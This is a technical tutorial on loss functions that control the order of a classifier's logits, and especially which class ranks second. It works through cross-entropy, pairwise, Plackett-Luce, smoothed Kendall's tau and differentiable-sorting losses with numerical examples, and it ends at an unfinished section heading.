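# Training a classifier's second choice: loss functions on the order of logits

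## What does it mean for a classifier to rank a class second?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. For example, it might assign photographs to kinds of animal and vehicle, or blood cells to cell types. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute a number called a logit for each class and predict the class with the highest logit. Sorting the logits from highest to lowest gives the class order for that input. Accuracy, the usual measure of a classifier, depends only on which class comes first. The second-ranked class is mostly a by-product of training, though some training methods, called ranking losses, are designed to control it.

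### Logits, probabilities and order

Take a network with four classes that outputs the logits cat 3, dog 1, truck 2 and ship 0 for some photograph. The softmax function turns these into probabilities. It raises $e$ to the power of each logit $s_i$ and divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

| Class | Logit | $e^{\text{logit}}$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3 | 20.09 | 0.644 |
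| Truck | 2 | 7.39 | 0.237 |
| Dog | 1 | 2.72 | 0.087 |
| Ship | 0 | 1.00 | 0.032 |

The class order is cat, truck, dog, ship. The logit gap, which is the highest logit minus the second-highest, is 1. The margin is the true class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class, so computing it requires the label. The margin is 1 if the photograph shows a cat and −2 if it shows a dog, and a negative margin means the prediction is wrong.

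The same class order can occur with very different probabilities. Adding 5 to every logit changes neither the order nor the probabilities, but doubling every logit keeps the order while raising the probability of cat to 0.865 and lowering that of truck to 0.117. A training method that fixes the order may therefore leave the probabilities almost unconstrained.

### What one labelled example leaves open

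The standard training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class $y$:

$$L = -\log p_y = -s_y + \log \sum_j e^{s_j}$$

If the photograph shows a cat, the loss is −3 + 3.440 = 0.440. Swapping the dog and truck logits, so that dog has 2 and truck has 1, leaves the loss at 0.440 because the cat logit and the four terms in the sum are the same. Bassam, Zhu and Bian (2025) state in *PLD* that, in general, any permutation of the wrong-class logits leaves cross-entropy unchanged. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2021) reach the same conclusion in *Rank4Class* from the formula, where only the correct class's term counts. They read cross-entropy as a limited ranking loss that promotes the true class above all the others but does not order the others.

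Cross-entropy still acts on the wrong logits. Its slope with respect to a wrong class's logit equals that class's probability, so a training step on the cat photograph pushes truck down harder (0.237) than dog (0.087). If dog had been second, the step would have pushed it down harder than truck. If the logits could move freely, repeated steps on this one photograph would bring dog, truck and ship closer to a three-way tie.

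### Why the second-ranked class still carries meaning

Networks train on many photographs, some of them ambiguous. Suppose that a certain kind of blurred image recurs, and that of every hundred such images, 60 are labeled cat, 30 dog, 8 truck and 2 ship. With the logits in the table, the average loss on these images is 1.180. Swapping the dog and truck logits doesn't change the loss on images labeled cat, but it lowers the loss by 1 on each image labeled dog and raises it by 1 on each image labeled truck. Because every hundred images include 22 more dog labels than truck labels, the average loss falls to 0.960.

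There is an exact result behind this. Write $\eta$ for the true label probabilities of an input, here (0.60, 0.30, 0.08, 0.02), and $p$ for the network's. As the short proof in *Dynamics to decision* (2026) sets out, the expected cross-entropy splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_i \eta_i \log p_i = H(\eta) + D_{KL}(\eta \,\|\, p)$$

The entropy $H(\eta)$, 0.948 in the example, depends only on the labels. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures the mismatch between the true and predicted distributions and is zero only when they are equal. An ideal classifier that minimises cross-entropy therefore outputs the true label probabilities. Statisticians call a loss with this property strictly proper, and *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) gives cross-entropy as the standard example. Since a higher logit always means a higher probability, the classifier's logits follow the order of the true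 probabilities, and the class it ranks second is the second most likely label.

The ideal minimiser is also perfectly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with probability 0.8 should be right. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. The common form of ECE uses only the probability of the first-ranked class.

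The theorem assumes unlimited data, a network flexible enough to represent the answer and training that finds the global minimum. Real training sets fall far short of unlimited data. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (Ren, Guo and Sutherland, 2022) points out that most datasets contain each input once, with one label, so the labels never show the 60–30–8–2 split for any single image. The paper tracks how predictions move during training, first on synthetic three-class data for which the true probabilities can be computed. On ambiguous or unluckily labelled examples, the prediction moved towards the true probabilities before turning towards the single label.

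Their explanation is that in each pass the network takes one step on the example itself and many on other examples. Steps on similar inputs also move this prediction, and the labels of those inputs together approximate the true mix. As the network learns to classify the similar inputs correctly, those steps affect the prediction less, and it moves toward the example's own label. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the raw paths are too noisy to read, but after smoothing they follow the same course, according to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025). These findings concern distances between probabilities. Neither work tracked the order of the classes, and a network can give the label cat almost all the probability and still rank dog above truck.

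A second cause is the network's last layer, which computes each logit by multiplying a feature vector by that class's weight vector. If the cat and dog weights point in similar directions, features that raise one logit tend to raise the other. In *Semantic Depth Matters*, Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025) compared these weight vectors in eight image networks trained on 100 classes. They linked the most similar classes and looked up each pair's closest common ancestor in WordNet, a dictionary arranged as a tree from general to specific. The ancestors were on average about 7 to 8 levels deep, compared with 8 to 9 for links drawn from WordNet itself, so the networks had grouped classes at a fairly specific level. In networks with deeper groupings, weight similarity also accounted for more of the confusions between classes.

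One network's weights for "robin" resembled its weights for "stage", which the researchers attributed to similar backgrounds and to instruments that look like branches. A second-ranked class can be meaningful, in that it reflects regularities in the training images, even if a person would not pick it.

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) makes the best-known case that these leftover probabilities are informative. In its example, a network may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot. The paper uses this information in distillation, which trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. It divides the logits of both networks by a "temperature" above 1 before applying softmax, which enlarges the small probabilities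 enough for the student to learn from them. Dividing by the temperature doesn't change the order of the classes.

Later measurements support the idea that the order is the stable part of a classifier's output. *Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch* (2024) compared teachers of very different sizes on a 100-class image set. The teachers largely agreed on which wrong classes were relatively close to the true one, while the spread of the wrong-class probabilities shrank as the teachers grew. In *What Do Students Learn?* (2026), the average wrong-class patterns of a teacher and its student had a cosine similarity of about 0.76, where 1 would mean the same direction. Both results concern a handful of related classes or class averages, so they provide little evidence about the low end of the order. Hinton and colleagues warned that very negative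 logits may be mostly noise because ordinary training barely constrains them, so a classifier's second choice is probably much more reliable than its fiftieth.

Neural collapse, a state that many networks approach late in training, raises a serious theoretical objection to all of this. The features of all training images in a class converge to one point, and the points for different classes end up equally far apart. With four classes, they form a regular tetrahedron. A cat image then gets identical logits for dog, truck and ship, so there is, as *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) puts it, "no systematic preference" for particular confusions. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) describes this state as the global minimum of cross-entropy when the classes are equally common. This does not contradict the earlier theorem, which concerns the whole population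 of images, including ambiguous ones, whereas collapse is the optimum for a finite training set in which every image has exactly one label.

Actual networks don't fully reach the symmetric arrangement. One reason, according to *Neural Collapse by Design*, is that with the usual penalty on the classifier's weights, training can lower the loss towards zero by shrinking those weights and enlarging the features to compensate, without producing that arrangement.

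Features that appear to have collapsed can still differ within a class. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five arbitrary pairs, such as cat with ship, and trained a network on the five labels until it converged. The features formed five clusters, as the theory predicts, but each cluster contained two visible sub-clusters. The researchers used automatic clustering to recover labels from these sub-clusters, and the labels were enough to train a ten-class classifier with 93% accuracy on test images. They did not examine class orders, but when several wrong classes are nearly tied, small residual differences of this kind determine which one ranks second.

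Training can improve on the second-ranked class that a classifier produces by default. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. On some images, people and the best conventionally trained network they tested agreed on the top class but differed systematically on the rest. They also introduced "second-best accuracy", which measures how often the network's second guess matches people's. Training on the human label distributions improved this score by 5% on average on held-out images.

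### Why anyone wants to choose the second-ranked class

The simplest use of a classifier's ranking is to give a person a short list to choose from. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), 450 paid participants each did one of three classification tasks, either unaided, with a fixed-length list of the model's top classes, or with a list whose length varied with the model's uncertainty. The fixed-length lists raised accuracy significantly in two of the three tasks, and the variable-length lists led to higher accuracy than the fixed-length ones in all three. Part of the benefit therefore came from the values used to rank the classes, not just from their order, since those values determine how long the list should be.

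People may also ignore a good second option. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed participants the language model GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. The model generated these answers as text; they were not read from its logits. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but the gain came mainly from questions the model answered correctly. On questions it got wrong, the improvement of 5.3 percentage points was not significant. Participants anchored on the first answer and discounted the second even when it was correct.

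The quality of the alternative also matters. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports an experiment in which showing people an alternative did not reduce their reliance on wrong advice. The researchers suspected this was because the alternative was even worse than the advice.

Other researchers want classifiers to make milder mistakes. As *H$^2$EDL* (2026) observes, plain accuracy counts calling a melanoma benign as the same error as confusing two subtypes of harmless mole. Its method builds a tree of classes into the network. On a set of aircraft photographs, accuracy stayed about the same, but 46.2% of the errors still named the right manufacturer, compared with 38.9% for ordinary cross-entropy. Bozorgpour (2026), in *HemaHier*, reports fewer and milder errors on bone-marrow cells, where mistaking one stage of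 maturity for the next is far less serious than mistaking one cell lineage for another. Neither result measures the second-ranked class, but both are indirectly related to it, because when the true class loses first place, a class that was already close behind it is a likely replacement.

The common severity score averages the tree distance between the true and predicted class over the errors alone. *Hier-COS* (2025) repeats a known complaint that a classifier can score better by making more mistakes, if they are milder. A classifier with ten errors at distance 3 scores 3. If it makes twenty more errors at distance 1, its score falls to 1.67, which counts as an improvement.

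The second-ranked class can also serve as a fallback when something else rules out the first. *Neural Network-based Classification of Crystal Symmetries from X-Ray Diffraction Patterns* (2018) found that its network's first prediction was right more often than its second, the second more often than the third, and so on, so the second is the next to try when the first is wrong. Top-k accuracy, the share of inputs whose true class is among the k highest logits, suits this use. But it cannot show whether an intended class came second on a correctly classified image, because that image counts as a top-2 success whichever class is second. Losses that aim at top-k accuracy have the same limitation.

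The last motive concerns deliberate attacks. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the classifier err; in a photograph, the change can be too small to notice. Adversarial training generates new examples of this kind throughout training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. Researchers judge the result by robust accuracy, the accuracy on inputs that a specified attack has tried to change. An attacker who will accept any error has to push the margin below zero, and switching to the second-ranked class requires the smallest change in logits. If attacked images usually end up in that class, choosing it during training also gives some control over which error the attacker causes.

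## How can a loss act on the order of logits?

The class order changes only when two logits cross. In the earlier example, the logits are cat 3, truck 2, dog 1 and ship 0. Dog stays in third place as its logit rises from 1 to 1.99, then overtakes truck just above 2. A score that depends only on the order, such as 0 for the desired order and 1 for any other, is therefore constant almost everywhere and jumps only where two logits tie.

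Networks can't learn from such a score, because they learn by gradient descent. Each training step computes the slope of the loss with respect to every logit, uses those slopes to find the slope for every weight, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Where the loss is flat, the slopes are zero and the weights don't change. *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART* (Burges, 2010) describes the same difficulty with measures of search quality, which are either flat or discontinuous at every point.

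The usual remedy is a surrogate, a smooth function of the logits that tends to be low when the order is right. *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2008) sets out the theory for search results, where most ranking losses began. The surrogates below use differences between logits. The sign of a difference shows which of two classes ranks higher, and its size gives the loss a slope, which the sign alone can't do. The drawback is that the loss now also depends on how far apart the logits are.

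Suppose the desired order is cat, dog, truck, ship. These four classes form six pairs, and the current logits order all of them correctly except dog and truck.

### Losses on pairs of classes

Take two classes $i$ and $j$, where $i$ should rank above $j$, and write $t = s_i - s_j$ for the difference between their logits. The pairwise hinge loss and the pairwise logistic loss are

$$L_{\text{hinge}} = \max(0,\, 1 - t), \qquad L_{\text{logistic}} = \log(1 + e^{-t})$$

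The hinge loss has slope −1 with respect to $s_i$ while $t$ is below 1, and slope 0 above that. The logistic loss has slope $-1/(1+e^{t})$. For both losses, the slope with respect to $s_j$ is equal and opposite, so each pair pushes one logit up and the other down by the same amount. According to the *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview*, the ranking method RankSVM uses the hinge loss and RankNet uses the logistic loss.

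| Desired pair | Difference $t$ | Hinge loss | Logistic loss | Size of logistic slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat above dog | 2 | 0 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| Cat above truck | 1 | 0 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| Cat above ship | 3 | 0 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| Dog above truck | −1 | 2 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| Dog above ship | 1 | 0 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| Truck above ship | 2 | 0 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| Total | | 2 | 2.242 | |

The hinge loss raises the logit for dog, lowers the logit for truck, and leaves the rest alone, if we take its slope to be zero for the two other pairs whose difference is exactly 1, where the slope jumps. Training on the hinge loss stops once every difference exceeds 1. The logistic loss never reaches zero, so it keeps widening gaps that are already in the right direction, though more and more weakly. Burges notes that it still separates tied items, where it equals log 2, and that it grows linearly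 for pairs that are badly wrong.

Both losses count every pair equally, which suits a classifier poorly. Burges, Ragno and Le give an example from search in *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions*. Suppose two of ten results are relevant, and they rank 1st and 10th. Eight irrelevant results rank above the lower one, which makes eight pairwise errors. Moving the relevant results to 2nd and 3rd leaves only two errors, but the top result is now irrelevant. For a classifier, the equivalent change could turn a correct prediction into a mistake.

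### The Plackett-Luce loss

The Plackett-Luce loss treats an order as a series of choices. Imagine drawing classes one at a time without replacement, where each remaining class has a chance proportional to $e$ raised to its logit. The probability of drawing the classes in the desired order $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots, \pi_C$ is a product of softmax probabilities, one for each draw. The loss is minus the logarithm of that product:

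$$L_{\text{PL}} = \sum_{k=1}^{C}\left[-s_{\pi_k} + \log \sum_{l=k}^{C} e^{s_{\pi_l}}\right]$$

Xia and colleagues introduced training on this loss and called it ListMLE. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows that with two classes, the loss is identical to the pairwise logistic loss.

In the example, cat has a 0.644 chance of coming first. Dog then has a 0.245 chance of coming second, ahead of truck and ship, and truck has a 0.881 chance of coming third, ahead of ship. The desired order therefore has probability 0.139, compared with 0.313 for the order the logits currently give. The table breaks down the loss and its slopes by choice. A negative slope means training raises the logit.

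| Choice | Loss | Cat | Dog | Truck | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, from all four | 0.440 | −0.356 | +0.087 | +0.237 | +0.032 |
| Dog, from the other three | 1.408 | 0 | −0.755 | +0.665 | +0.090 |
| Truck, from the last two | 0.127 | 0 | 0 | −0.119 | +0.119 |
| Total | 1.975 | −0.356 | −0.668 | +0.783 | +0.241 |

The cat row is ordinary cross-entropy. The dog row adds the preference for dog in second place by raising the dog logit, lowering truck strongly and lowering ship a little. If the logits could move freely, a single step of size 1 along the total slopes would take dog to 1.67 and truck to 1.22, which gives the desired order.

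If dog and truck swap logits, the dog term falls by exactly 1, from 1.408 to 0.408, because the dog logit rises by 1 while the sum inside the logarithm stays the same. Cross-entropy stays at 0.440. The truck term rises from 0.127 to 0.313 because truck's logit is now only 1 above ship's. The total falls to 1.161.

The dog term doesn't contain the cat logit, so it would keep falling even if the dog logit rose past the cat logit. Only the cross-entropy term keeps cat in first place.

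For any class $i$ with desired position $r_i$, the slope is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{PL}}}{\partial s_i} = \sum_{k=1}^{r_i} q_k(i) - 1$$

where $q_k(i)$ is the softmax probability of class $i$ among the classes still available at choice $k$. Cat takes part in one choice. Ship takes part in all of them and receives a downward push from each choice that another class should win.

Xia and colleagues proved that this loss is consistent, meaning that minimising it with unlimited data leads to the most probable order, provided that the training orders have a coherent pattern of preferences. They also asked whether a loss penalises wrong orders more than right ones, a property they call soundness. With two items, the Plackett-Luce loss falls steadily as the correct item's score moves further ahead. The loss of ListNet, an earlier method that matches a target distribution over orders, is lowest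 at one gap between the scores and rises beyond it, even though the order stays correct. ListNet's loss therefore acts partly on values, whereas the Plackett-Luce loss takes only an order as its target.

### Weighting the positions

The plain Plackett-Luce loss gives the top of the order no special importance, so with many classes the top contributes only a small part of the loss. For a network with 1,000 classes and equal logits, the loss totals about 5,912, of which the cross-entropy term contributes 6.9. The class that should come last gets a downward push of 6.49, while the class that should come first gets an upward push of just under 1. Much of the training signal goes to the bottom of the list, where a teacher's logits may be mostly noise, as Hinton and colleagues warned.

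Lan, Zhu and colleagues, in *Position-Aware ListMLE*, show with five items that this can favour the wrong answer. One set of scores reverses the top two items and orders the other three correctly. Another orders the top two correctly and reverses the last three. The Plackett-Luce loss is 3.21 for the scores with the wrong winner and 4.72 for the scores with the right one. Their remedy is to multiply each term by a weight $\alpha_k$ that falls with position:

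$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{C}\alpha_k\left[-s_{\pi_k} + \log \sum_{l=k}^{C} e^{s_{\pi_l}}\right]$$

The weights have to fall steeply. The formula Lan and colleagues used in their experiments gives 15, 7, 3, 1 and 0 for five items. In their example, those weights still produce the wrong winner, by 27.8 to 29.2. If the other weights stay the same, the first must exceed about 21 to reverse the result.

With weights (1, 0, 0, 0), only the cross-entropy term remains. The simplest way to control the second-ranked class and nothing below it is to use weights (1, $w$, 0, 0). In the example, the loss is then 0.440 + 1.408$w$, where $w$ sets how much second place counts relative to first. Weights can also vary from image to image. Bassam and colleagues take them from a teacher's probabilities, so a confident teacher puts nearly all the weight on one choice.

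Burges, Ragno and Le weight pairs instead of positions. Their method, LambdaRank, sorts the items by their current scores and sets the slopes directly, without first defining a loss. The version Burges later described multiplies each pairwise logistic slope by the amount a chosen quality measure would change if the two items swapped places. One such measure, NDCG, gives relevant items less reward at lower positions.

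If cat, dog, truck and ship have relevance grades of 3, 2, 1 and 0, swapping cat and dog would change NDCG by 0.213, but swapping dog and truck would change it by only 0.028. Multiplying each change by the pair's slope gives a push of 0.025 for the cat–dog pair, which is already in the correct order, and 0.020 for the dog–truck pair, which is reversed. NDCG weights first place so heavily that it provides a fairly weak signal about second place.

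Slopes set by hand may not be the derivatives of any loss. According to Burges and colleagues, such a loss exists if changing logit $j$ affects the slope for logit $i$ exactly as much as changing logit $i$ affects the slope for logit $j$.

### Partial lists

A complete order of 1,000 classes often contains more detail than anyone can justify. *Listwise Learning to Rank by Exploring Unique Ratings* (2020) similarly argues that training a Plackett-Luce model to choose one of several equally rated items can confuse it. The target can instead list only the classes whose places matter. The loss's effect then depends on which classes go into the denominators.

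Suppose the classes are cat, dog, truck and ship, and the list contains only cat and dog. One version normalises over the listed classes, so cat competes with dog, and dog then competes with no other class. The other normalises over all remaining classes, so cat competes with dog, truck and ship, and dog then competes with truck and ship.

| Normalised over | Loss | Cat slope | Dog slope | Truck slope | Ship slope |
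|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed classes only | 0.127 | −0.119 | +0.119 | 0 | 0 |
| All remaining classes | 1.848 | −0.356 | −0.668 | +0.902 | +0.122 |

If the normalisation includes only the listed classes, the loss pushes dog down, although dog is supposed to come second. The truck logit could be 100 without changing the loss, and truck would then be the prediction. *RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025), a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs, uses this normalisation. For its larger sets of classes, it lists the ten highest and ten lowest places. It adds cross-entropy because training on the listed classes doesn't guarantee that the intended class has the highest logit overall. Cross-entropy trains the intended class to have the highest logit, but an unlisted class can still come between first and second.

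Normalising over all remaining classes closes that gap, because every unlisted class then appears in every denominator and every term pushes its logit down. The loss becomes the first two terms of the full Plackett-Luce loss, or equivalently the full loss with weights (1, 1, 0, 0). *TreemapMix* (Bassam, Garbers et al., 2026) uses a weighted form of this loss on images assembled from several photographs, where the class of the photograph with the largest area should rank first. The loss does not constrain the order of the unlisted classes, so swapping the truck and ship logits leaves it at 1.848.

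### Smoothing Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau is a standard measure of agreement between two orders. It is the number of pairs in the same order in both minus the number in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. In the example, tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.667. If there are no ties, the share of misordered pairs is (1 − tau)/2, an identity that appears in *A review on ranking problems in statistical learning* (2019). In the example, this share is one sixth.

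Written with signs, tau multiplies the sign of each desired difference by the sign of the corresponding logit difference and averages the products. The sign function causes the flatness. Guan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Logits Distillation with Plug&Play Kendall's τ Ranking Loss*, replace it with the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that runs smoothly from −1 to 1:

$$\tilde\tau = \frac{2}{C(C-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j<i} \tanh\big(k(t_i - t_j)\big)\,\tanh\big(k(s_i - s_j)\big)$$

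Here $t_i$ is a teacher's logit for class $i$, $s_i$ is the student's, and $k$ sets the steepness of the curve. The loss is minus $\tilde\tau$. Because the teacher's differences also pass through the curve, pairs that the teacher barely separates count for less. If only a desired order is available, +1 or −1 can take the place of the teacher's factor. The slope of the loss for a student logit is

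$$-\frac{2k}{C(C-1)}\sum_{j \neq i}\Big[1 - \tanh^2\big(k(s_i - s_j)\big)\Big]\tanh\big(k(t_i - t_j)\big)$$

Guan and colleagues print half this value, but the difference disappears into the weight that they give the loss.

*DiffKendall* (2023), which applies the same idea to image features, proves that the smoothed value approaches the true tau as the curve gets steeper. But a steeper curve also brings back the original problem of near-zero gradients. With $k = 1$ and a target of ±1 for each pair, the smoothed tau in the example is 0.614, and the curve for the reversed dog–truck pair has a slope of 0.42. With $k = 10$, the smoothed tau matches the true tau (0.667) to seven decimal places, but the slope falls to about 0.00000008. *DT^2* (2026), which trains simulators to rank decision policies, describes the same trade-off between matching tau closely and keeping gradients smooth.

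The curve flattens for badly reversed pairs as well as for well-ordered ones. At a difference of −5 with $k = 1$, its slope is 0.0002, whereas the pairwise logistic loss has a slope of 0.99. A smoothed tau may therefore do little to raise a class that starts far below its intended place.

Guan and colleagues value the loss mainly because it gives more weight to classes with low probabilities, which have almost no effect in ordinary distillation. This is less useful for controlling which class ranks second, because with 100 classes, only 99 of the 4,950 pairs (2%) involve the intended second class.

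They also argue that the loss doesn't interfere with ordinary distillation late in training, because a student that matches the teacher's probabilities also matches its order. This is true of the exact tau, but the smoothed version still has a nonzero slope when the student's logits equal the teacher's. With two classes, $k = 1$ and a gap of 1 in both teacher and student, the slope with respect to the student's gap is −0.32, so the loss keeps widening the student's gap even though it already matches the teacher's.

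### Differentiable sorting

Another approach is to make the sorting step itself smooth, so that any loss on ranks becomes trainable. A class's rank is 1 plus the number of classes with higher logits. Replacing each yes-or-no comparison with a sigmoid, a smooth step from 0 to 1, gives a soft rank:

$$\tilde r_i = 1 + \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda(s_j - s_i)}}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the soft ranks are 1.44 for cat, 2.88 for dog, 2.12 for truck and 3.56 for ship. The desired ranks are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the sum of squared errors is 1.931. Minimising this sum amounts to maximising Spearman's correlation, another standard measure of agreement between orders. A larger $\lambda$ brings the soft ranks closer to whole numbers and, as with tau, flattens the slopes.

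*SoDeep* (Engilberge, Chevallier and colleagues, 2019) uses this formula, with ranks counted from 0, as a baseline for a learned sorter. The sorter is a network trained on random lists of numbers paired with their exact ranks, then placed between another network's scores and the loss. On test lists, the formula had an error of 0.035 and the best learned sorter had an error of 0.0033. Because logits have no upper or lower limit, they may fall outside the range on which the sorter was trained. The paper suggests bounding the scores as one remedy.

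Soft ranks can also be computed by adding random noise to the scores and averaging the resulting ranks, an older method that *Differentiable Ranks and Sorting using Optimal Transport* (2019) describes. With standard Gaussian noise on each logit, dog ranks above truck in about 24% of draws, and that share grows smoothly as the dog logit rises.

*Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking* (2020) treats each possible list of ranks as a corner of a solid, which has 24 corners for four classes. Exact ranking selects one corner, and the selection doesn't change until two logits cross. Adding a penalty lets the result move smoothly through the solid between corners, and the computing time grows only slightly faster than the number of classes. But if the logits are far enough apart relative to the penalty, the result is still a corner and the slope is zero again.

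Several other methods produce a table of probabilities, with one row for each place and one column for each class. Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Top-k Classification Learning*, compare four of them. The simplest, SoftSort, builds each row in three steps:

1. Sort the logits and take the value at the chosen place. For second place, this is 2.
2. Measure each class's distance from that value: 1 for cat, 0 for truck, 1 for dog and 2 for ship.
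3. Apply softmax to the negative distances. The result is 0.197 for cat, 0.534 for truck, 0.197 for dog and 0.072 for ship.

Applying the same steps to first place reproduces the ordinary softmax probabilities. Sorting networks, another of the four methods, compare pairs of values in a fixed sequence and swap any pair that is in the wrong order. The differentiable version swaps them partially. For example, comparing dog at 1 with truck at 2 might output 1.73 and 1.27 instead of 2 and 1. Multiplying the swap weights across the sequence gives the table of probabilities.

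A loss built on a smooth sort controls which class ranks second only if it uses that class's entry in the second row of the table. Petersen and colleagues aim at top-k accuracy, so their loss uses only the true class's column. With equal weight on top-1 and top-2 success, the loss for cat is −log(0.644 + 0.5 × 0.197) = 0.298, and it stays at 0.298 if dog and truck swap logits. A loss that places dog second would use dog's entry in the second row, giving −log 0.197 = 1.627, and would fall to 0.627 after the swap.

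Errors and computation grow with the number of classes. For 1,000 classes, Petersen and colleagues sort only the 16 highest logits and add the true class if it is missing. A loss that trains the second choice would also need to add the intended second class.

### Adding a constant and multiplying the logits

All of these losses depend on differences between logits, so adding the same constant to every logit leaves the losses unchanged, but multiplying every logit by a constant can change them. In the table below, the middle column swaps the logits of dog and truck, which produces the desired order, and the last column then doubles every logit.

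| Loss | Current logits | Dog and truck swapped | Swapped, then doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.440 | 0.440 | 0.145 |
| Pairwise hinge | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairwise logistic | 2.242 | 1.242 | 0.420 |
| Plackett-Luce | 1.975 | 1.161 | 0.415 |
| 1 − smoothed tau ($k = 1$) | 0.386 | 0.132 | 0.018 |
| Squared error of soft ranks ($\lambda = 1$) | 1.931 | 0.408 | 0.040 |
| 1 − exact tau | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |

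Doubling the correctly ordered logits leaves their order unchanged but lowers the Plackett-Luce loss by almost as much as correcting the order did. Once the order is right, a network can therefore keep reducing most ranking losses by becoming more confident. The hinge loss is an exception as long as every difference stays above 1. When the order is wrong, larger logits can increase the loss. For example, doubling the current logits raises the Plackett-Luce loss from 1.975 to 2.306.

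A loss can also stay the same when every logit is doubled but change when a constant is added to all of them. RankCosine, a search method that Xia and colleagues examined, behaves this way because it measures the angle between the model's scores and a set of target scores. If the targets and the logits are both (3, 2, 1, 0), the loss is zero. Adding 5 to every logit raises the loss to 0.054, although neither the order nor the softmax probabilities have changed.

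## Which orders can a network learn, and do they hold on new inputs?

The worked examples so far let each logit move freely, but a network's last layer ties the logits together. It computes all of them from the same list of features $h$, using one weight vector and one constant, called a bias, for each class:

$$s_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$$

With few features and many classes, some orders are out of reach for every possible input, whatever the loss.

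### Counting the achievable orders

With a single feature $h$, the graph of each logit against $h$ is a straight line. Suppose training produces the logits 0 for cat, $h - 0.5$ for dog, $3h - 4.5$ for truck and $7h - 24.5$ for ship. Two classes swap places only where their lines cross.

| Value of the feature | Class order |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Cat, dog, truck, ship |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | Dog, cat, truck, ship |
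| 1.5 to 2 | Dog, truck, cat, ship |
| 2 to 3.5 | Truck, dog, cat, ship |
| 3.5 to 4 | Truck, dog, ship, cat |
| 4 to 5 | Truck, ship, dog, cat |
| Above 5 | Ship, truck, dog, cat |

Four lines form six pairs, and each pair crosses at most once. The order therefore changes at most six times, so at most seven of the 24 possible orders appear. *Ranking Patterns of the Unfolding Model and Arrangements* (Kamiya, Orlik and colleagues, 2004) derives the same count for people who rank options by distance from their own position on a line. With $m$ options, the count is $1 + m(m-1)/2$.

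Different weights and biases can make different orders available, but never more than seven. In this network, cat can come first only if dog comes second, so the order cat, truck, dog, ship from the earlier example never occurs. Only six of the twelve possible pairs of first and second class occur.

For more features, the count comes from a theorem that Good and Tideman proved in 1977. As Carbonero, Castellano and colleagues (2021), in *Permutations of point sets in Rd*, state it, the maximum number of orders for $n$ points in $d$ dimensions is

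$$Q(n,d) = c(n,n) + c(n,n-1) + \dots + c(n,n-d)$$

where $c(n,k)$ is an unsigned Stirling number of the first kind, the number of permutations of $n$ items that have exactly $k$ cycles. For four classes, the terms are 1, 6, 11 and 6, so one feature allows 7 orders, two allow 18 and three allow all 24.

The theorem concerns points ranked by their distance from a movable point $h$, but the same count applies to logits. Kamiya, Takemura and Terao (2010), in *Ranking patterns of unfolding models of codimension one*, show why by expanding the squared distance from $h$ to each point $\mu_i$. The term $\|h\|^2$ is the same for every point, so ranking by closeness means ranking by $\mu_i \cdot h - \|\mu_i\|^2/2$, which is a logit with weight vector $\mu_i$ and bias $-\|\mu_i\|^2/2$.

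According to *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011), the number of reachable orders of $n$ classes grows roughly like $n^{2d}/(2^d d!)$ for a fixed number of features $d$, far more slowly than the $n!$ possible orders. The figures for ten classes below come from *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022).

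| Features | Achievable orders of ten classes | Share of all orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 0.001% |
| 2 | 916 | 0.03% |
| 5 | 342,964 | 9.5% |
| 8 | 3,265,920 | 90% |
| 9 or more | 3,628,800 | 100% |

In general, a network can produce every order of the classes if its number of features is at least the number of classes minus one. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) point out in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* that image classifiers usually have more features than classes, so most of them meet this condition. A translation model may choose among 30,000 word fragments using only 512 features, so some orders are unavailable to it.

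### Classes that can never come first

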